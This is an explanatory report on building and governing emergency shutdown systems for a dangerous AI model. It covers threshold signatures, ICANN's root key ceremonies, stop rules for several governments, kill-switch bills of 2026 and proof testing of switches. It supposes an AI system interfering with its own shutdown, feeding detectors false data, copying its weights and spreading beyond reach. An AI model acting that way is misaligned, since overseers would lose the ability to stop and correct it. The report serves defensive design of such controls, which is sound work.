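The simplest way to enforce such a rule is to give every site its own key and have each actuator check the signatures separately. A threshold signature enforces the same rule with a single public key. Each holder has a share of the matching private key, and any M holders can together produce one signature without assembling the key.

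The method builds on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any two of five sites must be able to sign. Whoever sets up the system picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each site one point on it. Site 1 gets 10, site 2 gets 13, site 3 gets 16, and the other two sites get the next points. A site can't learn anything about the key from its own point, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Any two sites can combine their points to work out the line and recover the key. Sites 1 and 3, for instance, calculate 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 7.

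If they did this, however, the complete key would exist on some computer, and an attacker could steal it from there. Threshold signatures avoid this by combining signatures instead of shares. In a toy version, the order to stop becomes a number h, and the signature is the key times h. Site 1 sends 10h and site 3 sends 16h. Anyone can combine them:

1.5 × 10h − 0.5 × 16h = 7h

The result is the same signature that the key 7 would have produced, though neither site has calculated 7. In this version, anyone who knew h could divide the signature by h to find the key. To prevent this, real schemes use arithmetic in which multiplying is easy but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. If three sites have to sign, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

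The person who draws the line knows the key, so a careful operator would have the sites generate their shares jointly, without anyone ever seeing the whole key. FROST, a threshold scheme for which internet researchers published a specification in 2024, can work with shares generated this way. Its signers must exchange two rounds of messages with a coordinator, so they have to be in contact at the same time, which is a disadvantage in an emergency.

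For five sites and six data centres, separate signatures are the better choice. The votes can arrive in any order and by different routes, each actuator can identify which sites voted, and the operator can apply the rule about different designs. Threshold signatures make more sense for the AI chips with embedded off-switches described earlier, which have a public key built into their wiring. The authorising body could then replace its key holders without changing the chips.

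An attacker who recorded a genuine order could send it again later and cause a false stop, because its signature would still be valid. Each order should therefore contain a serial number, and the actuators should reject any number they have already used.

### The internet's root key

The internet's address directory has relied on a master key under shared control since 2010. The key belongs to the top level of the directory, called the root, and signatures that depend on it let computers check that an answer from the directory is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in two US facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside key holders hold a ceremony at one of them to sign the keys for the next quarter.

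The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before the device containing the root key will sign anything. Each facility has its own seven officers. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), the officers hold physical keys to safe deposit boxes in the facility, where the cards that activate the device are kept, rather than parts of the root key itself. Seven other people hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it.

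Key holders can't be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current holders under 17 countries, including Chile and Sri Lanka. By the formula above, a three-of-seven threshold can withstand two corrupt officers while two honest ones are absent. Absences are common enough that IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of travel problems, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

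In 2020, two ceremonies in a row could not go ahead as planned. The first was due on 12 February in El Segundo. The day before, staff found a faulty lock on a safe containing the signing equipment. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says that the service was not at risk and that the ceremony could move to the replica facility in Virginia if necessary. Instead, a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling into the safe. On 15 February, Davies (2020), who runs IANA, wrote that the safe was open and that the ceremony would begin around midnight UTC.

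Then the pandemic kept the key holders from travelling. This was more serious, because the root's signatures work like an expiring permission. In ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), the board warned that without new signatures, checks on the directory would start to fail around the world in July. It approved four options, in order of preference:

| Option | What would happen | Main weakness |
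|---|---|---|
| A | Hold the April ceremony as planned in Virginia | Key holders had to cross closed borders |
| B | Use only the three Virginia officers based in the US | One illness would stop the ceremony |
| C | Use only staff in Los Angeles | No outside key holders in the room |
| D | Suspend signing | High risk of widespread outages |

ICANN held the ceremony on 23 April with limited staff. Under the plan reported by The Register, key holders would post their keys in tamper-evident bags and watch by video as staff used them. Staff would also produce signatures covering nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, announced a similar ceremony for February 2021 with seven local staff.

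Spreading the key holders around the world reduced the risk that they would conspire, but it also let one event keep most of them away. ICANN could continue because its rules allowed an exception. According to ICANN slides from 2020, the facilities can operate in a disaster without the minimum number of key holders, but the conditions for doing so "have not been well defined". Someone could also misuse such an exception. ICANN guarded against this with an outside auditor, live video and published records, which make misuse easier to detect but can't physically prevent it.

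The operator can avoid some of these problems because each site has its own signing device, so voters never have to travel. IANA's policy, by contrast, allows up to 30 days' notice for a ceremony. If the operator wants an override for missing voters, it should define in advance who can use it and when, and should assume that an attacker will try it first. It should also be wary of signing permissions to run in advance. A nine-month supply of signatures protected the root, but whoever held a similar supply of permissions could keep the model running long after a decision to stop.

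Critics have also objected that both facilities are in one country. *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, argues for moving one of them to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. The Register asked whether extra sites abroad would help or increase the security risk. A 2008 US proposal, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have gone further and divided the key among several operators. The invented operator already has its five sites on three continents, so its remaining problem is which governments should hold keys or be able to compel the people who do.

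### The objection that a kill switch is itself a weakness

NVIDIA, whose chips run many AI models, argued in an August 2025 post that the safest choice is not to build a shutdown switch at all. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its products. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

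NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they create single points of failure. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it that others could exploit. NVIDIA accepts optional software that users control, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone, but objects to permanent controls held by someone else.

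NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, since customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can turn off. The objection is strongest against a secret switch with a single key, built into hardware that the owner can't change. Requiring several keys removes one single point of failure, but a design flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures would still be present in every chip. The objection is much weaker against the invented operator, which knows about its own switches, can repair them, and can already turn off its servers. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to shut the service down even without an emergency system.

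In *Who controls the off switch?* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2010), Cambridge researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria raised the same concern about electricity. Britain planned to replace 47 million meters with smart meters that could be turned off remotely, mainly so that energy companies could move people who didn't pay their bills to prepayment. Anderson and Fuloria describe how an attacker might take over the central control system, turn off millions of homes and then lock the energy company out of its own meters. Electricians would have to restore power house by house, which could take weeks. Much of the harm would come from the company being unable to turn the power back on remotely.

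They suggest several defences, and most of them can be adapted to the six data centres.

**Shared keys.** If an attacker got hold of one company's key, a second company could use another key to take over the first company's meters. That second key could also be used to attack the meters, so Anderson and Fuloria suggest requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together. The operator's voting rule does the same for stop orders. Anderson and Fuloria also suggest keeping a backup key in a vault in case the main key is stolen, but they warn that an attacker who works at the company might get past this protection.

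The regulator's equipment could limit meter takeovers to a few thousand a day, so that a thief could not take over every meter at once. The operator can't limit stop orders this way, because all six data centres have to stop together, but it can limit restarts to one data centre at a time.

Local staff at the data centres should be able to stop the servers without anyone's permission but never to start them alone. Prepayment meters limit local control in a similar way. Many have a button that releases a small reserve of electricity when the credit runs out, but an unlimited "on" button would let criminals steal power. For the data centres' customers, the equivalent reserve is the simpler model, which the operator keeps available under a separate permission.

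**Delay.** Anderson and Fuloria would have the meter warn a household about 14 days before switching it to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before anyone lost power. An AI operator should delay the restart rather than the stop, because a 30-minute delay before stopping would leave a dangerous model running for half an hour in every emergency. The operator could require three of the five sites to approve a restart, then wait 30 minutes, during which any site can object. An objection should extend the wait only once, so that a single corrupt site can't keep the service down indefinitely. With a 0.38% chance of a forced stop each year, the 30-minute wait adds about seven seconds of outage a year on average.

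TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports a kill-switch law in principle, warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a shutdown button would attract people who hope to take control of it, forge orders or demand a ransom. Ransom would be less profitable, though still possible, if customers had a substitute and the operator could restart within an hour or two. The objection is stronger when a false stop would kill people and there is no substitute. In that case, the operator may need to require more votes for a shutdown or keep those customers on a separate system.

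### Keeping the stop path separate

An AI system might interfere with its own shutdown, so the stop path should share no credentials or network with the system it stops. This separation also protects against human intruders. At the Saudi plant, the attackers could go through the plant's computer systems to reach the safety controllers, which were supposed to limit the damage.

The invented operator's trigger sites therefore need their own network connections to the actuators, and the people who vote should sign with a dedicated device instead of their everyday computers. The programs and settings for the stop path should be in a separate store, with separate administrators. The signing keys must never be on the servers that run the model, even in a backup.

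The two systems must connect somewhere because an actuator has to act on the servers, but access should go in one direction only. The program that ends jobs can have an account on the servers that only lets it end jobs, and no account on the servers should give access to that program. The breaker is easier to separate because it cuts the power without exchanging data with the machines it feeds. Readings from the electricity meter can go to the trigger sites over the stop network.

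Automatic detectors are harder to separate because they have to monitor the model's activity. An attacker who controls the model's servers could feed a detector false data to hide a problem or fake one. A detector should therefore run on its own machines, with no key that counts towards a full stop and no power to cancel a human vote.

A separate network costs more, and because it carries little traffic, a broken link could go unnoticed for months. The operator can have every trigger site send each actuator a signed test message once a minute and alert staff after several failures. The test messages must have a different format from stop orders so that no error or attacker can turn one into the other.

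## Deciding who may order a stop across companies and countries

A government can order the staff at a trigger site to vote for a stop, or forbid them to. The invented operator has two trigger sites on continent A, two on B and one on C. If each continent's sites are in a single country, the governments on A and B can each force a worldwide shutdown under the 2-out-of-5 rule, because each can compel two votes. The government on C can compel only one, which is enough for a freeze but not a shutdown. The operator chose these locations to survive fires and cable faults, but the choice also determined which governments can force a shutdown.

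The operator can prevent any one country from ordering a stop alone by requiring the two votes to come from different countries. If each site is silent 10% of the time, the chance of a missed stop is then about 0.2%. Requiring votes from different designs gave the same figure, because both rules divide the sites into groups of two, two and one. The operator could give each country its own design, so that a single check enforces both rules.

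The new rule is weaker against a government that forbids its sites to vote. If A's government does this, a stop needs one vote from B and one from C's only site, and the chance of a missed stop rises to about 11%. Adding a second site in C, the sixth overall, would lower that to 2%, though it would do little against technical faults.

### One government's order and a worldwide withdrawal

A government can also give its order to the company instead of to a site, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the law article *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, and used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so everyone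 lost access.

The government pointed to a known way to bypass the model's safeguards, but it published neither the order nor a specific finding of danger. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

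The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to screen requests and block the bypass.

The withdrawal went further than the order because there was no record of customers' nationalities. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The invented operator could stop six data centres in a fraction of that time, but it could not sort its customers by nationality in 90 minutes if it had never asked for that information. An operator that can close access by country and by customer has a better chance of obeying a narrow order without cutting off more people than the order requires, although a customer's location doesn't reveal the nationality of the person typing.

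A stop must also reach any company that resells the model. Anthropic, for example, sells its models both directly and through the cloud platforms of companies such as Amazon and Google. A model sold this way is fully withdrawn only when the platforms also refuse requests for it. The invented operator should settle this by contract before it lets anyone resell its model. A promise to act on request is weak, since a reseller might wait for its own lawyers. It would be safer to make the reseller's copies depend on the same expiring permission as the operator's own, so that they stop within about an hour even if nobody at the reseller answers the phone. The contract with each data centre's landlord should also specify whose signed order is enough to open the breaker.

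### Four rules for three governments

Suppose the three governments want to agree in advance on a rule for when they can make the operator stop. Government A might later demand a stop because it has mistaken a harmless test for an attack. Government B might refuse because it relies on the model, and Government C might not answer because a cable fault has cut off its officials. The operator would see the same thing if the attack were real, so the rule has to give a tolerable result in both cases.

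To compare the rules, we assume that each government fails to support a needed stop 20% of the time, and that half of these failures happen because it is unwilling and half because nobody can reach it. We also assume that each government mistakenly demands a stop once every ten years and takes 19 days to withdraw the demand, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable. These figures are illustrative, and we treat each government's failures and mistakes as independent of the others'.

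| Rule | Result of one demand, one refusal and one silence | Chance of missing a needed stop | Service lost to mistaken demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | All six data centres stop until A relents | 0.8% | 5.7 days a year |
| A majority decides | No stop | 10.4% | 0.7 hours a year |
| All must agree | No stop | 48.8% | Close to zero |
| Any one may pause for 24 hours, and a majority may extend | All six stop for up to 24 hours | 0.8% for the pause | 7 hours a year |

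Requiring all three governments to agree is the worst choice for an emergency because it misses nearly half of the needed stops. Any government can block a stop, even just by being out of reach. A majority rule still works if only one of the three problems occurs. It fails in the example because B and C are both missing, so a stop would not happen even if A were right.

The calculated chance of missing an emergency is close to zero when any one government can stop the model, but this assumes that a government that sees the danger will act. People who share the power to stop something sometimes leave it to each other. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked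 stop button, although anyone was allowed to. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Three governments with equal powers could likewise each wait for another to stop the model and take the blame for the outage. Each should therefore name an official who must say yes or no to a shutdown within a set time.

The fourth rule limits the harm of a mistake by A to one day. A pause here means a full stop with a time limit, so jobs end and customers have to use the simpler backup model. The main benefit is that it gives officials time to collect missing votes. Suppose governments that can't be reached at first take six hours on average to answer, with response times following the same exponential pattern as the network outages. After 24 hours, only about 2% of them still haven't answered. The chance that the operator can't get a majority for a needed extension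 then falls from 10.4% to about 3%, even if no unwilling government changes its mind. Under a plain majority rule, the late votes would arrive too, but the dangerous model would keep running until they did.

On these figures, a six-hour pause would be too short, because 37% of the governments that were out of reach would still not have responded when it ended. A 72-hour pause would leave enough time to reach nearly all of them, but it would triple the service lost to mistakes to about 22 hours a year.

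The rule needs a few more terms to work:

1. Two governments can end a pause early as well as extend it.
2. A government that has used its pause can't use it again for 90 days without a second government's support. Otherwise, A could renew its mistaken pause every morning. Even if all three governments took turns, they could keep the model off for only three days.
3. When a pause lapses, the operator decides whether to restart. An automatic restart would reward an agent, or an attacker, that cut the governments' communications and waited.
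4. The operator's own sites can still order a stop at any time, whatever the governments decide.

Each of the three governments could hold a signing key that the actuators accept only for a pause of at most one day. Threshold signatures would let several ministries share one key. If a thief has a 2% chance per year of getting each key, the three keys together add about 1.4 hours of expected outage a year. A key that could order an unlimited stop would be far more dangerous to hand out.

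It is optimistic to assume that governments err independently, as it is for switches. Allies share intelligence, so one false report could mislead two of them and produce a mistaken majority. The officials who vote for an extension should therefore have to look at the operator's own evidence, such as its logs, rather than rely on A's account of it.

### Stopping in one place while others carry on

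Any of the three governments can ignore the agreement and turn off the two data centres on its own territory. US stock markets had trouble with a partial stop of this kind during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A large automated sale of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price, hit a market that was already falling. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, then recovered much of the loss within minutes.

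The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that briefly slowed trading in any share whose price moved too fast. Other exchanges had no matching rule and continued automated trading. Orders that could not go through quickly in New York went to those exchanges, where few buyers remained. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40 that day, sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes before.

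The slowdown in New York was at most a contributing cause. The regulators traced the crash mainly to the large sale and to traders who withdrew from the market. They also described how the Chicago exchange where the futures traded stopped automatically for five seconds at 2:45 pm. The pause seems to have helped, since prices steadied and then began to rise when trading resumed. Every order for those futures went through that exchange, so sellers could not trade the same contract elsewhere during the pause.

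Regulators responded with pauses that applied on every US exchange. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. Under new market-wide rules introduced in 2013, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

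Coordinated halts can still do harm if people try to get ahead of them. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the small gap between the two thresholds, because traders who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second.

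The six data centres resemble the exchanges of 2010. If government A turns off its two, failover moves their customers to the other four, which have enough spare capacity to serve everyone. The model would keep running on servers that A's officials can't reach. A local stop ordered by a government should therefore set off the worldwide freeze, as a local button does. To stop the model itself, A would have to use its 24-hour pause. Like the 15-minute halts, the pause covers every location and ends at a time known in advance, so hospitals and banks can plan for it.

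### The law in late 2026

Most of the recent American and British proposals give the decision to order a stop to one official or leave it to the company. None of the proposals uses a pause that ends unless a majority extends it.

| Proposal | Who would order a stop | Testing of the switch | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Secretary of Homeland Security | An audit, but only after an order | In committee on 26 November |
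| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | Not part of the public debate in September | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| California's executive order | Still to decide | Officials must study continuous independent checks | Recommendations due on 16 November |
| Sobel amendment, UK Commons | A government minister | Regular emergency exercises | The government did not endorse it |
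| Clement-Jones amendment, UK Lords | The state | Not part of the reported dispute | The government rejected it |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, covers companies that offer a powerful model to others. Developing the model must have taken computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

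A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end its users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill would also require the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an older version, and whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

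After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these stops after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, so in the terms of the table of rules, one party may stop and also decides when to relent, unless a court intervenes.

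The bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. The smallest company it covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine for defiance would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the model. For a company that earns $20 billion a year from a model, the same fine would be about a third of a day's revenue.

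The bill contains nothing about how many switches a company needs, where to put them or how often to test them. A single program that one employee can run from one office might satisfy it. The audit of a company's compliance comes after an order, too late to catch a hidden fault before it causes a missed stop. The department would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and those could cover the number, placement and testing of switches. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may treat legal requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and do no more. A company could do this by installing one untested switch to satisfy the bill.

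The bill might also not cover the incident that prompted it. It defines an incident as occurring outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. One could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company. A clearer definition would spare officials that argument during an emergency.

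On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress did not, he would have to introduce it again.

#### The Senate bill and California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.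 The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the day before Kennedy's request that senators expected none of their AI bills to move.

Giving companies control of the switch reduces the risk of political misuse, but it doesn't help when a company is unwilling to stop, which was one of the three problems the governments' rule had to handle.

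Two days after the Senate dispute, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI. According to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the order told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch is feasible, but did not impose one. A mandatory switch would still need a new law, and Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. The agencies' recommendations could lead to a special session of the state legislature, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

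California's order pays more attention to testing than the House bill does. It requires officials to consider whether an independent organisation should continuously verify that a developer's switch works, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. Federal law could limit what the state does next. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have barred states from adding certain duties, including third-party audits. In November, however, one of its sponsors circulated a plan that would let states keep stricter rules.

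#### Britain's data centre amendments

In spring 2026, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to fix the problem and set up monitoring before resuming.

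This was the only one of the five proposals to specify both where the equipment should go and that people should practise using it. Its weakness was that the government would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. If the court heard the challenge before the shutdown, an agent could keep running through days of argument. A fixed-length pause would work better, because the court could hear the case while the data centre was off.

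Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for such emergency powers. The government refused, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's reason was that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

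That is true, but there is still a case for a narrower power. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group supported Sobel's amendment, argued that ministers need to be able to act when someone uses a British data centre to attack computer systems. Turning off that data centre could help even if other countries did nothing.

The government instead proposed its own amendment on 19 October, to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller's opinion piece on the bill's return to the Commons, *Cyber security*, describes the amendment as a power to gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This power could provide better evidence for deciding on a later stop, but it does not allow anyone to order one.

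The bill also leaves out many small sites. It covers independent data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, but the threshold is 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site just below the lower threshold could hold nearly 100 such servers, far more than an agent needs to keep running.

### Cutting the power and sharing the right to stop

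Colgan and colleagues, whose six-rung ladder ends with the electricity grid, find that if a US company refused to stop a dangerous agent, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. The realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. This finding applies to a moderately dangerous system, for which officials would probably try to follow the law. In a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

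They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because it gives the Secretary power over the company that offers the model, but not over the utility or a landlord that only houses the servers. The bill would not cover the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' licensing scenario unless the firm had earned $500 million from the model. It might cover the developer, but the developer could not stop the firm's copy.

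Perez proposes to solve this by dividing the power to stop among everyone who is able to halt part of a system. He argues that the term "kill switch" makes a legal problem look like an engineering one, and he breaks it into four questions:

- What can anyone actually interrupt, where, and how quickly?
- Who has the authority to do it?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts when people disagree?

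For the Fable 5 order, only the first question had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The company and the government disagreed about the other three.

His proposal has two layers. The first includes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where somebody can halt it, an emergency power over infrastructure such as data centres, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. The second provides backup channels in case a stop fails, and measures to contain and repair the harm. Under such a law, the invented operator, its resellers and its landlords would all have to keep working switches, and none could assume that another had one.

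Perez supports this with a study of about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies sorted the incidents by rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority. For physical harm and for agents, the means were usually missing.

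The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because a system that somebody stops before it does harm may never enter the database. The difference between the two groups is more useful. For agents, it suggests that a law about who may order a stop will achieve little unless companies also build the actuators. Perez's survey of 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam found binding requirements to stop in only seven, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and requires companies using them to suspend use when they have reason to suspect a danger, but it doesn't specify who else may order a suspension.

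Perez acknowledges that dividing the power risks stopping too much. If a developer, a cloud company and a landlord can each stop the whole service, their mistakes add up, just as false votes do under a 1-out-of-N rule. The operator can limit this by giving each company power over its own part only. A landlord could stop one data centre, and a reseller could stop its own customers' access. Only the trigger sites, or a government using its pause, could stop all six data centres.

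### Sites beyond a government's reach

Governments usually control foreign servers through the company that runs them. The US order to Anthropic worked abroad because Anthropic could turn off its models everywhere. Britain may be seeking similar powers abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the October amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their platforms. The AI Kill Switch Act would let US officials investigate abroad where the law allows. Neither power would help much against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country ordering the stop.

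An unwilling government can also block a stop at the data centres on its own territory. Suppose B orders the staff at its two data centres to ignore a stop command that the other countries support. The other four data centres would stop, but the model would keep running in B. The main defence would then be the expiring permission. Renewal requires three of the five issuing sites, and B has only two, so its data centres would stop within about an hour unless B sent engineers to bypass the timer and the breaker. To make a bypass less useful, the operator could keep the key that decrypts the stored weights outside B. The servers could then not reload the model after a restart, though copies already in their memory would remain usable.

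If the model has spread to unknown computers in many countries, even three governments in full agreement may not be able to stop it. RAND's Vermeer examined options for this case. Disconnecting large parts of the internet could slow the system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But it would severely disrupt essential services and would probably not work completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes. A specialised AI program that hunts down the copies would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and it might itself get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide.

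Officials would also have to agree that they had reached that point. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The definition covers cases where human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Three governments could accept it and still disagree about whether oversight was adequate in a particular case. Colgan and colleagues list such slow agreement among the reasons a shutdown might fail, along with a developer that is unwilling, unable or compromised. The governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing beforehand on observable events that justify a pause, such as an agent copying its own weights or a data centre continuing to run after a valid stop order.

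## Testing the switches and restarting afterwards

Most of the American and British proposals of 2026 would require a kill switch, or let officials order a stop, without requiring regular tests. This is a serious gap because a broken switch can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Periodic trials of the switch, called proof tests, let staff find such faults before an emergency.

### How faults build up between tests

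Let h be the number of hidden faults that a switch develops per year, and T the time between tests in years. Just after a successful test, the switch almost certainly works. The chance that it is dead then rises in a nearly straight line, reaching about h × T just before the next test. Staff repair any fault they find, and the chance falls back to zero. The average height of a line that rises from zero to h × T is half its final height:

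average chance of a missed stop ≈ h × T / 2

The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2024) derives the same formula by integrating over one test interval. With the running example's 0.02 hidden faults a year, it gives:

| Test interval | Chance that a trigger is dead just before the test | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 1% |
| Three months | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| One month | 0.17% | 0.08% |
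| One week | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The 1% in the running example therefore assumes yearly tests. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a rule of thumb that the number of real demands per year, multiplied by the test interval in years, should be far below 1. An operator that expects one real stop order a year and tests yearly gets a product of 1, which breaks the rule. An emergency is then as likely as a test to reveal a fault.

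Testing more often doesn't always help, because a test can disable the switch. If a test disables a trigger for an hour, monthly tests make it unavailable 0.14% of the time, more than the 0.08% caused by hidden faults. Weekly tests raise the 0.14% to 0.6%. The best interval between tests in this example is about 39 days. If the trigger can still send a real vote during a test, the operator can test as often as it likes.

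Repairs need the same care. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, consider two devices that back each other up, with a repair that takes a month. Disconnecting both devices to repair one adds about 15 missed stops per 10,000 demands, compared with about 0.4 if engineers disconnect only the broken device.

Most tests will find no faults. The operator has five triggers and twelve actuators, and if each develops an average of 0.02 hidden faults a year, staff will find about one fault every three years. A clean record is weak evidence that faults are this rare, because the chance of three years without one is 36% at this rate and would still be 13% if faults were twice as common.

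### What an incomplete test leaves behind

The formula assumes that a test reveals every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be infeasible or even dangerous. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons why tests miss faults. Some devices, such as canisters that suppress explosions, would not survive a test. Others can't be tested normally while the plant is running, or can't be tested without endangering workers. A test can also miss a fault in one of two duplicate devices if it checks only that the pair works.

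Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, handle this by splitting the faults into two groups. If a test finds a share C of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after L years, then:

average chance of a missed stop ≈ C × h × T / 2 + (1 − C) × h × L / 2

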